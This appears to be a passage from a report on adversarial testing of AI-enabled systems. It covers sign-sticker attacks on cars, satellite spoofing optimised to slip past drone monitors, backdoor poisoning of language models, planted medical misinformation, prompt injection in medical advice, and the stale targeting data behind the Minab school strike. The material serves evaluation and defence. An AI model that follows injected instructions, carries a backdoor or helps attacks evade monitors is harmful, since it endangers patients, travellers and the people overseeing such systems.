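| Altered image | The whole model | Every pixel, slightly | Any wrong answer |
| Altered road sign | Similar public models | Stickers on the sign | The car to miss the sign |
| False satellite signal | The navigation software and the drone's movements | The measured position, within a limit | A failed mission without an alarm |
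| Poisoned training data | Where developers collect text | A few hundred web pages | Bad behaviour when a secret phrase appears |

An attack's success rate can only be interpreted alongside its threat model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a sticker design whose success varied with the target. The sticker's inventors reported that it hid signs 63.5% of the time from the model they had designed it on, but only 18.9% of the time from a different model. On commercial cars, it worked in one of ten combinations of car, sign and sticker.

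### Searching for the worst small change

For image models, the usual test looks for the most harmful change within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. The change to pixel value j is δⱼ, and ε is the largest change allowed. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε is often 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness, a change people hardly notice.

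Nobody can try every change, so testers use gradient ascent, as in the hospital study by Pias and colleagues. For images, they use only the gradient's sign, which moves every pixel value by the same small step η. They cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat:

δ_new = clip(δ_old + η · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε)

A typical test uses 100 steps of 2/255.

If the search finds a wrong answer, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on the altered image, but if it finds nothing, either the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak. One cause of weak searches is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives no useful direction even though harmful changes exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field with testing software, describes how often this misleads developers. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a set of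 four attacks. They measured lower accuracy than the original developers had in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

### Certificates and their small bounds

A formal certificate is a proof that no change within the limit ε alters the model's answer. This is easy to calculate for a model that only adds up weighted pixel values, because the score can change by at most ε · Σ|wⱼ|, where the wⱼ are the weights. If Σ|wⱼ| is 50 and ε is 8/255, the score can change by at most 1.6. An image that scores 2 above the decision threshold is therefore safe, but one that scores 1 above it can be pushed below the threshold if its pixels have room to get brighter or darker.

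Deep networks have no such simple formula. One option is bound propagation, which calculates layer by layer how far the outputs could move. Talluri's software supports it for networks with fewer than a million parameters, but modern image detectors often have tens of millions.

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all noisy copies would give that answer, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can alter it:

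R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is √(Σδⱼ²), σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993, and R is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, a total distance of √3, or 1.73. The certificate therefore doesn't cover one blackened pixel, let alone a sticker. A larger σ would increase R for the same p, but the extra noise would also make the image harder to recognise. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a camera that takes ten images a second would need 10,000 runs of the model every second.

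Certificates can also be wrong if the software that produces them has errors. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Why fixed attack suites and averages mislead

Most claims of robustness are based on attacks that failed, because certificates cover so little. Developers usually run a fixed suite of attacks, which makes their scores comparable. Talluri reviewed nine sources from 2020 to 2026 and ranked their untested assumptions by consequence. The most consequential was that such a suite represents safety.

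A fixed suite of attacks goes out of date as researchers invent new ones. One defence, which used an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it, looked robust until Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) calculated its gradients correctly and repeated its random cleaning often enough. If a test counts an image as safe only when every attack on it fails, adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. The score is therefore an upper limit on the system's true robustness, and reports should give the suite's date and version with it.

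Averaging a model's accuracy over several kinds of attack hides how poorly it does against the most effective one. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which the worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where averages had improved. Talluri then used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, to test ten models built to withstand small changes to every pixel. The tests also included changes with other limits, such as a limit on their sum, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

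The models' accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across all the kinds of change than on the kind they were built for, and 23.5 points lower on the most harmful kind. The difference between the average and the worst case was therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 23.5.

Even a model's score against the most harmful kind of attack can be too high, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose a model withstands attack A on 60% of images and attack B on 60%. Its lowest score against a single attack is 60%, but if no image is vulnerable to both, the model withstands both attacks on only 20% of images.

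Talluri's results are good evidence against relying on a single score. They do not predict how much accuracy a driving system would lose, because they come from tiny photographs and the software's thresholds were tuned on the same leaderboard used for the tests.

### Altered signs on commercial cars

In a physical test, the team prints the altered pattern, attaches it to a real object and drives or flies past. It repeats the run with an untouched object, and ideally with a plain sticker of the same size, to check whether any effect comes from the pattern or just from covering part of the object. The team also has to record distance, speed and light, since a pattern that works at noon may fail at dusk.

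Wang and colleagues tested stickers designed to hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs from four recent cars, all from best-selling brands in the US. They rebuilt three published methods and used each one to design stickers on two public models. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The team made three drives for each combination.

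| Method | Reported success on other models | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful stickers hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but that car still recognized the altered speed-limit signs. The method with the best published results failed every time, so success on research models poorly predicted success on these cars.

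The null results are weaker evidence than they seem. A sticker that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time, so three failures rule out only higher success rates. The team also drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 miles per hour, it has less than four seconds to read the sign, so hiding the sign may be easier.

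Part of the explanation may be that some cars remember signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed it. To hide a sign from such a car, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If each of n moments is independent and the attack works at each with probability p, then

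chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it from the whole system only 35% of the time. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment fools the system 65% of the time. These figures assume that successive images are independent, which they are not, but the direction of the effect is clear. Testing the detector alone overstates the danger of hidden signs and understates the danger of fake ones.

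Memory cannot fully explain why cars resisted the attacks, because the car that did not retain signs was never fooled and the car that was fooled did retain them. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and their evidence supports no stronger claim.

### Are small-perturbation tests realistic?

Critics object that an opponent who could adjust every pixel inside a car's computer could switch off the brakes instead. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, largely supports this objection. It concludes that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary cyber protection, and that standard benchmark datasets do not adequately simulate operational attacks. The sign tests support this view.

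Defenders of the tests reply that an opponent may not need access to the target model, because an attack designed on one model sometimes works on another. The National Academies agree, and the two stickers that hid stop signs show that such an attack can work on a commercial product. The defenders also argue that a model has learned to rely on the wrong features if its answer changes when the picture looks the same to a person.

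The worst small change to an input is not a very convincing guide to accidental noise, although some treat it as one, because a model that is fragile against an attacker can still be steady in ordinary noise. In a model that adds up 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size |w|, the worst change of size ε per pixel shifts the score by 3,072 · ε · |w|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by √3,072 · ε · |w|, about 55 times less.

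The tests are worth running because they require few resources and can expose a fragile model early. But they cannot replace tests in which the attacker has only the access expected in use. An authority deciding whether to approve a car or a drone should give more weight to tests with that limited access.

### False satellite-navigation and lidar signals

An attacker can also deceive a sensor without touching the vehicle. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so a transmitter that imitates those signals with altered timing can make it report the wrong position. A lidar calculates distance as the speed of light times the pulse's travel time, divided by two. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late therefore makes an object appear 15 metres too far away.

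Testers can add false positions or lidar points to the data in software, which is cheap and repeatable. This shows how the vehicle responds, but testing whether an attacker could produce the signal requires hardware. Because false navigation signals can endanger nearby aircraft and ships, testers usually feed them to the receiver by cable or work in a shielded room.

Many vehicles check satellite readings against their own motion sensors. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, tested whether false positions could pass such checks and still ruin a mission. The simulated drone had to reach a goal among moving aircraft. A filter predicted its position from the motion sensors and corrected the prediction with satellite readings, and a neural network chose the drone's velocity. The filter's monitor calculated

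D = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

where y is the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and S describes how large the filter expects that difference to be. The monitor rejected a reading if D exceeded a threshold. In one dimension, D is y²/S. If the expected standard deviation is 2 metres and the threshold is 9, any difference of up to 6 metres passes.

An error of that size may be harmless over an empty field and fatal beside another aircraft. The harm depends on how strongly the error changes the drone's commands, which for small errors is approximately

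Δa = J · G · K · δ

Here δ is the false offset, K is the share of it that the filter accepts, G converts the estimated position into the network's inputs, and J is the sensitivity of the network's commands to those inputs. The monitor's formula contains neither G nor J, so the monitor cannot distinguish a harmless offset from a dangerous one.

Panda searched for dangerous offsets in four steps:

1. Calculate each false offset from the drone's current state, using adjustable weights and a fixed maximum size.
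2. Fly many simulated missions and record both the loss in mission performance and the share of satellite readings that failed the check.
3. Use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, to choose the next weights. The same idea is useful in searching simulations for rare failures.
4. Keep the attacks that no other attack beats on both harm and stealth, and fly them again, because some will have looked good by luck.

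Without interference, the drone completed about 98% of its missions. The table compares two simple attacks with the two that Panda selected. The alarms come from neural networks trained to recognise normal flight, which were not part of the search.

| False signal | Missions completed | Flights with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Swings back and forth | 59% | about 100% |
| Simple additive offset | 45% | 30–40% |
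| Optimised, two versions | 28–29% | 10–15% |

The optimised attacks raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Four monitors that examined the filter's differences did little better than guessing, with AUC scores of 0.50 to 0.56. Another monitor, a one-class support vector machine that examined the flight path, raised an alarm in about 20% of the attacked flights.

Ranking these attacks by how often they set off an alarm would put them in the wrong order, because the attack that nearly always set one off did the least harm in the table. With the optimised attacks, about 71% of missions failed and at most 15% raised an alarm from the neural networks, so at least 56% failed without one. Testers should judge every run by what happened to the vehicle and count failures without an alarm separately. A high detection rate for large, obvious faults does not show that a monitor will detect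 an attack by someone who has studied it.

The experiment was a simulation with a single navigation network. Panda added the offsets directly to the measurements, so it is unknown whether a transmitter could produce them accurately enough against a moving drone. The search also needed many trial runs against the same network, so an attacker would need a close copy of it. Such an attack may therefore not be easy, but the monitors have the same weakness whether or not it is.

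Panda found a signal that might help reveal an attack: a second network, supplied with the navigation network to predict future reward, tended to predict too high a reward over whole attacked flights. But the reward included the true distance to obstacles, which a real drone may not know.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also plant false or malicious material in a system's training data months before the system is in use. The aim may be to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Language models can also be attacked while in use, for example through instructions hidden in the text they read.

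To test resistance to backdoors, researchers poison a model themselves:

1. Choose a trigger and a bad behaviour that is easy to measure.
2. Add a known number of poisoned documents to the training data and train the model.
3. Measure how often the model misbehaves with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but wrong trigger.
4. Train the model further on clean data, as a developer would, and measure again.

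Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest such experiment up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or parts of words). The poisoning was meant to make a model write nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

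The team measured nonsense by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th of n tokens. Predictable text has a low perplexity and random text a high one. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

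Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the size used here, but 250 were enough, or 0.00016% of its training data. Larger models learn from more clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

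The backdoor made models write nonsense, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The result does not mean that 250 web pages could make a medical or driving model dangerous. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally use. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

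Later studies have found mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survived all the later clean stages in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned share of the training data was 0.1%, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor that survives. A second way of writing the poisoned documents left a much weaker backdoor.

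The surviving backdoor had almost no visible effect without its trigger. The models produced the malicious output at most 0.06% of the time on prompts that lacked the trigger. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones.

Poisoning can also make a model repeat false claims without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The study's supplement distinguishes the medical terms that the researchers attacked from control terms that they left alone, which helps separate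 the effect of the poison from general inaccuracy.

This kind of poisoning is easier to find than a backdoor because an ordinary question about the affected drug or disease can reveal it. The researchers proposed checking the models' answers against a structured database of medical facts, which could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the study by the technology site Hackster. A hospital would still need to know how many correct answers the check flags by mistake.

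Searching a finished model for backdoors is hopeless if the trigger could be anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word phrases. The National Academies therefore recommend restricting access to the training data, and testing the monitor by planting a simulated backdoor and checking that it detects the resulting failure. Passing this test shows that the monitor can catch one known kind of misbehaviour, but not that the model has no backdoor, so a buyer also needs records of where the training data came from and who could change that data.

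## Misleading information given to language-model systems

A hospital may use a language model to summarise a patient's notes, and a military staff may use one to search intelligence reports. These systems receive claims rather than measurements. Unlike poisoned training data, a false claim in these documents reaches the model while it is in use. A monitor can detect a frozen camera because the picture stops changing, but a false sentence can have the same grammar, vocabulary and tone as a true one. Testers therefore run the same case with and without the false claim and compare the answers.

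### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester runs each case once with true information and once with a single item that is false, outdated or in conflict with the rest. Everything else stays the same. As in a removal test, the tester runs the true version again to see how much the answers vary by chance.

*Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement by the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, summarises a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The researchers took a hospital discharge note for bleeding caused by an inflamed gullet and added the advice to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance. The table shows how a tester could build a fuller set of test cases from the same note, with the last three rows added as illustrations.

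| Version of the note | A safe summary for the patient |
|---|---|
| Original | Repeats the doctor's instructions |
| With the false advice about milk | Omits or questions the milk and keeps the rest |
| With a drug list from two years ago | Asks which list is current |
| With two different doses of one drug | Points out the conflict and does not pick a dose |
| With a true but unusual instruction | Repeats it without objecting |

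The last version checks for needless objections.

Testers measure how often the answer changes, how often the model questions the planted item, and how confident the answer sounds. Suppose that a model summarises 180 of 200 original notes correctly. With a false sentence added, it gets 70 of those 180 wrong, but it happens to get right four that it had got wrong before. If b is the number of cases that got worse, c the number that improved and n the total, the loss of accuracy is

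(b − c) / n = (70 − 4) / 200 = 33 percentage points

If the model expressed doubt in ten of the 70 new errors, a reader would have had no warning in the other 60. Those 60 would be the most dangerous, especially if the summaries sounded certain.

The *Lancet Digital Health* study used discharge notes with one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. Mount Sinai reports that the study tested nine models, while Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports 20. According to the latter, the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall and in almost 47% when it was in a discharge note. The researchers conclude that a claim's style has more effect than its truth on whether these models accept it. The gap between 32% and 47% does not prove this, because the notes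 and the Reddit posts contained different claims, and the training data may include many pages that debunk popular myths. The study's comparison of several wordings of the same claim would be stronger evidence.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it lacks the medical knowledge, so testers should first ask the question without the misleading information. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to do so. More medical training data would not fix that failure, but the researchers found that training on how to respond to such requests helped. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) separates some possible causes by stating a false claim with no source, with one invented study or with several invented authorities. It does this both in the first question and after the model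 has answered.

The wording of test items can reveal the answer. *MedFabric* (2026) points out that older test collections pair true statements written by people with false ones written by language models, so a program can tell them apart by writing style. It also argues that tests make detection look too easy when they supply the correct evidence with the false statement. A hospital system may have no such evidence, or may retrieve the wrong page.

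A biased input may sway a language model even when it is clearly labelled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The medical facts were the same with and without the advertisement, so the comparison isolates its effect.

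### Planted medical details

The best-known test of this kind appeared in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or medical test. They gave the models the cases first alone and then with a one-line caution that some of the information might be inaccurate.

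One test gave six language models 300 cases containing invented medical details. HealthDay reported that these included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", and that one model described the non-existent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder. A model made an error if it repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. HealthDay gives error rates from 50% to 82%, depending on the model, while Medical Economics (2025) puts the highest at 83%.

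Mount Sinai's announcement says that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", but the average error rates given by Respan, a software vendor, fell by about a third, from 65.9% without the caution to 44.2% with it. Respan also notes that changing the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, did not help.

The same group repeated the test on GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that it accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. A journal published this work in 2026. Another Mount Sinai-led study that year tested short safety reminders on 20 models. With the reminders, 19 of the 20 models made fewer potentially harmful choices, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

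| Test | Measure | No warning | Warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, 2025 | Invented detail accepted | 65.9% | 44.2% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Invented detail accepted | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |
| 20 models, 2026 | Potentially harmful choice | 16.6% | 10.1% | 39% |

Without a warning, the newer model was no more sceptical than the older one, but a warning helped it far more, plausibly because it was better at following instructions, including the instruction to be careful. If so, a hospital's results depend heavily on the text that its software supplier puts before each question, and testing the model without that text is weak evidence of how the finished product will perform. The last row measures a different kind of error from the first two, so its lower rates do not show that models improved between 2025 and 2026.

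When given a warning, a model could also achieve a low rate of accepting false details by doubting every rare term, including the names of real but uncommon diseases. To detect this, testers would need to add the same warning to cases with true but unusual details and count how often the model wrongly objects to them.

Invented terms make scoring simple because anything a model says about them is wrong unless it questions or denies that they exist. However, they are less realistic than a real drug entered in the wrong patient's chart, so the error rates measure a weakness under test conditions and do not predict how many patients would receive wrong advice.

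Two models with the same error rate could pose very different risks, because some made-up details do more harm than others when a model accepts them. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions on orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic ones, because a dentist who acts on a made-up treatment protocol may harm a patient, whereas a made-up citation mostly wastes time.

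### Conflicting and outdated documents

In many medical systems, a retrieval program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's prompt, so that the system doesn't rely on the model's memory. This can correct the model's errors, but only if the program finds the right document and the model uses it. A tester has to check both steps, because a search that returns a withdrawn guideline needs a different fix from a model that doesn't use the current one.

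In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models could tell an authentic treatment guideline from an altered one. They wrote 500 hospital cases and, for each, gave every model two guideline excerpts in random order, one authentic and one with a single harmful alteration. The model had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and explain its choice.

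The models chose the altered excerpt in 40.6% of the 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Order mattered more than content. The models chose the authentic excerpt 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. Replacing a sound guideline with a dangerous one lowered the first excerpt's chance of selection by only 19 percentage points, to 63.3%.

A fairer test runs each case in both orders and passes the model only if it chooses the authentic excerpt both times. At these rates, the model would pass at least 19% of cases (82.3 + 36.7 − 100) and at most 36.7%. The ordinary accuracy of 59.4% is much higher, and it applies only if each excerpt comes first equally often. An attacker or a poor search program may regularly put the bad document first.

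In about two thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as equivalent in its explanation, even when one lacked a safety warning. Average confidence was 0.75 for right choices and 0.65 for wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for 19 of the 21 models. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a doctor would therefore miss many errors.

Models chose excerpts labelled as out of date only 11.9% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of alteration. They chose excerpts with a drug warning removed 61.7% of the time. These rates by type are less reliable than the overall figure, because the counts behind them add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500. The difference is still large enough to suggest that the models relied more on visible labels than on medical content. An old document without such a label is a harder test, and a more realistic one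 where staff forget to mark documents as withdrawn.

The three models that reason at length before answering averaged 71.2%, and the other 18 averaged 57.4%. Even the best, DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 78.2% overall but was right less than half the time on missing warnings and wrong doses. The test is limited in what it can predict because models had to pick one of the excerpts, although the best response to a conflict may be to refuse both, and could not look anything up. The researchers did not test people on the same excerpts, so it is unclear how much better a busy doctor would do.

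To test how a retrieval system handles outdated documents, a tester can put a current guideline and its predecessor into the collection and run a search, then repeat it once with the dates removed and once with the current version missing. When the current version is missing, the system should say how old its source is. The collection should also include guidelines that are old but still valid.

### Hidden instructions

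A retrieved document can contain commands as well as claims. A language model receives the document and its user's request as one sequence of words, and may follow a command in the document as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A paired test compares how the system responds to a clean document, the same document with a harmless extra sentence, and the same document with an added instruction. The harmless sentence shows whether the model reacts to any extra text or only to the instruction. If the system can act, for example by ordering a drug, the tester should check the order itself, since the written answer may look normal.

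*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that inserted instructions succeeded in 102 of 108 trials (94.4%) with three commercial models. Two models followed the instructions every time, and the third resisted in six of its 36 trials. One fairly mild scenario, the promotion of ginseng, accounted for 45 of the trials, and the instructions succeeded in all of them. Without those trials, the success rate is still 90% (57 of 63). In pregnancy scenarios, which included some drugs that can harm a fetus, the instructions succeeded in 15 of 18 trials.

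In the guideline experiment by Omar and colleagues, excerpts with inserted commands won 43.8% of the time, close to the average for all alterations. Some models' answers praised the command as standard procedure. Deleting a warning was at least as effective as inserting a command, so a filter that checks only for suspicious commands would miss much of the danger.

A robot that uses a vision-language model can also read instructions in its surroundings. Unlike a car that fails to recognise a stop sign because of stickers, the robot reads the words correctly but gives them too much authority. It still needs to respond to some text, since a delivery robot should obey a sign that says the footpath is closed. A test could send it past the same spot with a blank board, a genuine closure notice and a notice that tells robots to do something unsafe. The acceptance criterion might allow signs to change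 the route but never the speed limit or the distance from people. A separate conventional controller can enforce those limits whatever the model commands, as one did for the simulated rover that received blank images.

### The school in Minab

Old records can mislead a system even without an attacker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an estimated 120 children died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total, and Iranian state media reported 182.

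US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. It helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The official record listed the school as part of a naval base, although signs of the change had been public for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show new separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input.

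Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that, according to US officials, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was part of Maven, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role. The case is therefore evidence about stale data in a fast decision system rather than about a language model's error.

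The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school strike by 26 November. An official told KEYT, a Californian television station, that investigators sent them to Central Command in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the elections of 3 November. Press accounts of the contents, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), list outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The UN mission has reported finding grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

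A test with stale records would mix sites whose use is known to have changed with sites whose use has stayed the same. The staff taking part would not know which were which.

| The system receives | The tester checks |
|---|---|
| An old record with its date | Whether the display shows the record's age |
| The same record without a date | Whether the system treats it as unverified |
| An old record and a recent image that conflicts with it | Whether anyone gets an alert about the conflict |
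| An old record, with the correction in a separate database | Whether any search reaches the correction |
| A current record of an unchanged site | Whether the system raises a needless alert |

The fourth row matches what reporters describe in Minab. A model cannot use a note that its software never searches, so failing this test would suggest a problem with the databases rather than the AI. The test would also require the buyer and the supplier to agree beforehand which of them must detect old data. Central Command staff and Palantir seem to have had different expectations about this.

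The age of records matters more when the list of sites is long. If a share λ of sites changes use each year, a record that is A years old has a 1 − e^(−λA) chance of being out of date. With an assumed λ of 2% and records seven years old, that chance is 13%, so about 130 records in a list of 1,000 would be out of date. The true share for the Iranian targets is unknown.

Nobody can say whether such a test would have prevented the strike. The military already had an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. Commanders could also have ignored a poor test result.

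### Testing the person and the system together

Doctors and commanders are supposed to catch these systems' errors, but fluent, confident advice can lead people to defer to it. Reviewers may also have the same false information as the software. Semafor notes that people working from the old Minab records would have had little reason to doubt the target.

A joint test compares how people perform alone, with correct advice and with wrong advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, used short fictional cases in which some recommendations were deliberately incorrect. A physician checked that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. Without that check, a participant who sensibly rejected a recommendation mislabelled as correct would seem distrustful.

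If the system is right in a share a of cases, and people are right in a share r of cases after correct advice and w after wrong advice, their joint accuracy is

a · r + (1 − a) · w

Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time when working alone, 92% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. A system that is right 90% of the time raises their accuracy to 88.3%. If misleading documents lower the system's accuracy to 59.4%, the average in the guideline experiment, the doctors are right only 77% of the time and would do better without it. The system helps only when its accuracy is above about 68%, and a trial that used only clean data would not show that misleading documents can push it below that level.

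Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice shows which of them change a right answer to a wrong one. But it may make them defer less than they would at work, where the advice often comes first. Randomly assigning people to the three conditions avoids this problem but requires more participants.

Tests should also cover reviewers' workload. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so neither figure shows how long anyone spent reviewing the school. A tester can measure the effect of pace by planting stale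 records in an exercise and speeding it up. If reviewers caught 90% of the stale records at ten cases an hour and 40% at sixty, the authorisation would have to limit the pace of work as well as the system's error rate.

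## Searching simulations for failures and estimating how rare they are

Freezing a camera or planting a stale record tests for a danger that someone has already thought of. Many accidents result from an unlucky sequence of ordinary events, such as a late turn, a slow reaction and a small sensor error, and nobody can list every such sequence. A computer can simulate thousands of them and look for the ones that end in an accident.

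Testers may want to know whether the system can fail at all, or how likely a failure is in actual use. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. In the table, x stands for everything that varies between runs, such as weather, traffic and sensor errors, and p(x) is its probability in actual use.

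| Task | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the system fail |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | The failing x with the highest p(x) |
| Failure-probability estimation | The total probability of every failing x |

A search can be very good at the first task and give no answer to the third, because it picks dangerous runs on purpose.

### Adaptive stress testing

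Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X at the time, and the researchers reported their findings to the developers.

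AST treats each simulated encounter as a game against an opponent, a learning program that moves once per step. The state s is the situation at that moment, including the aircraft's positions and speeds. The opponent chooses a disturbance x, which here means how the pilots turn, climb or change speed when ACAS X has not told them what to do. The simulator then moves forward by one second, ACAS X reacts, and the opponent receives a reward:

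- R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other;
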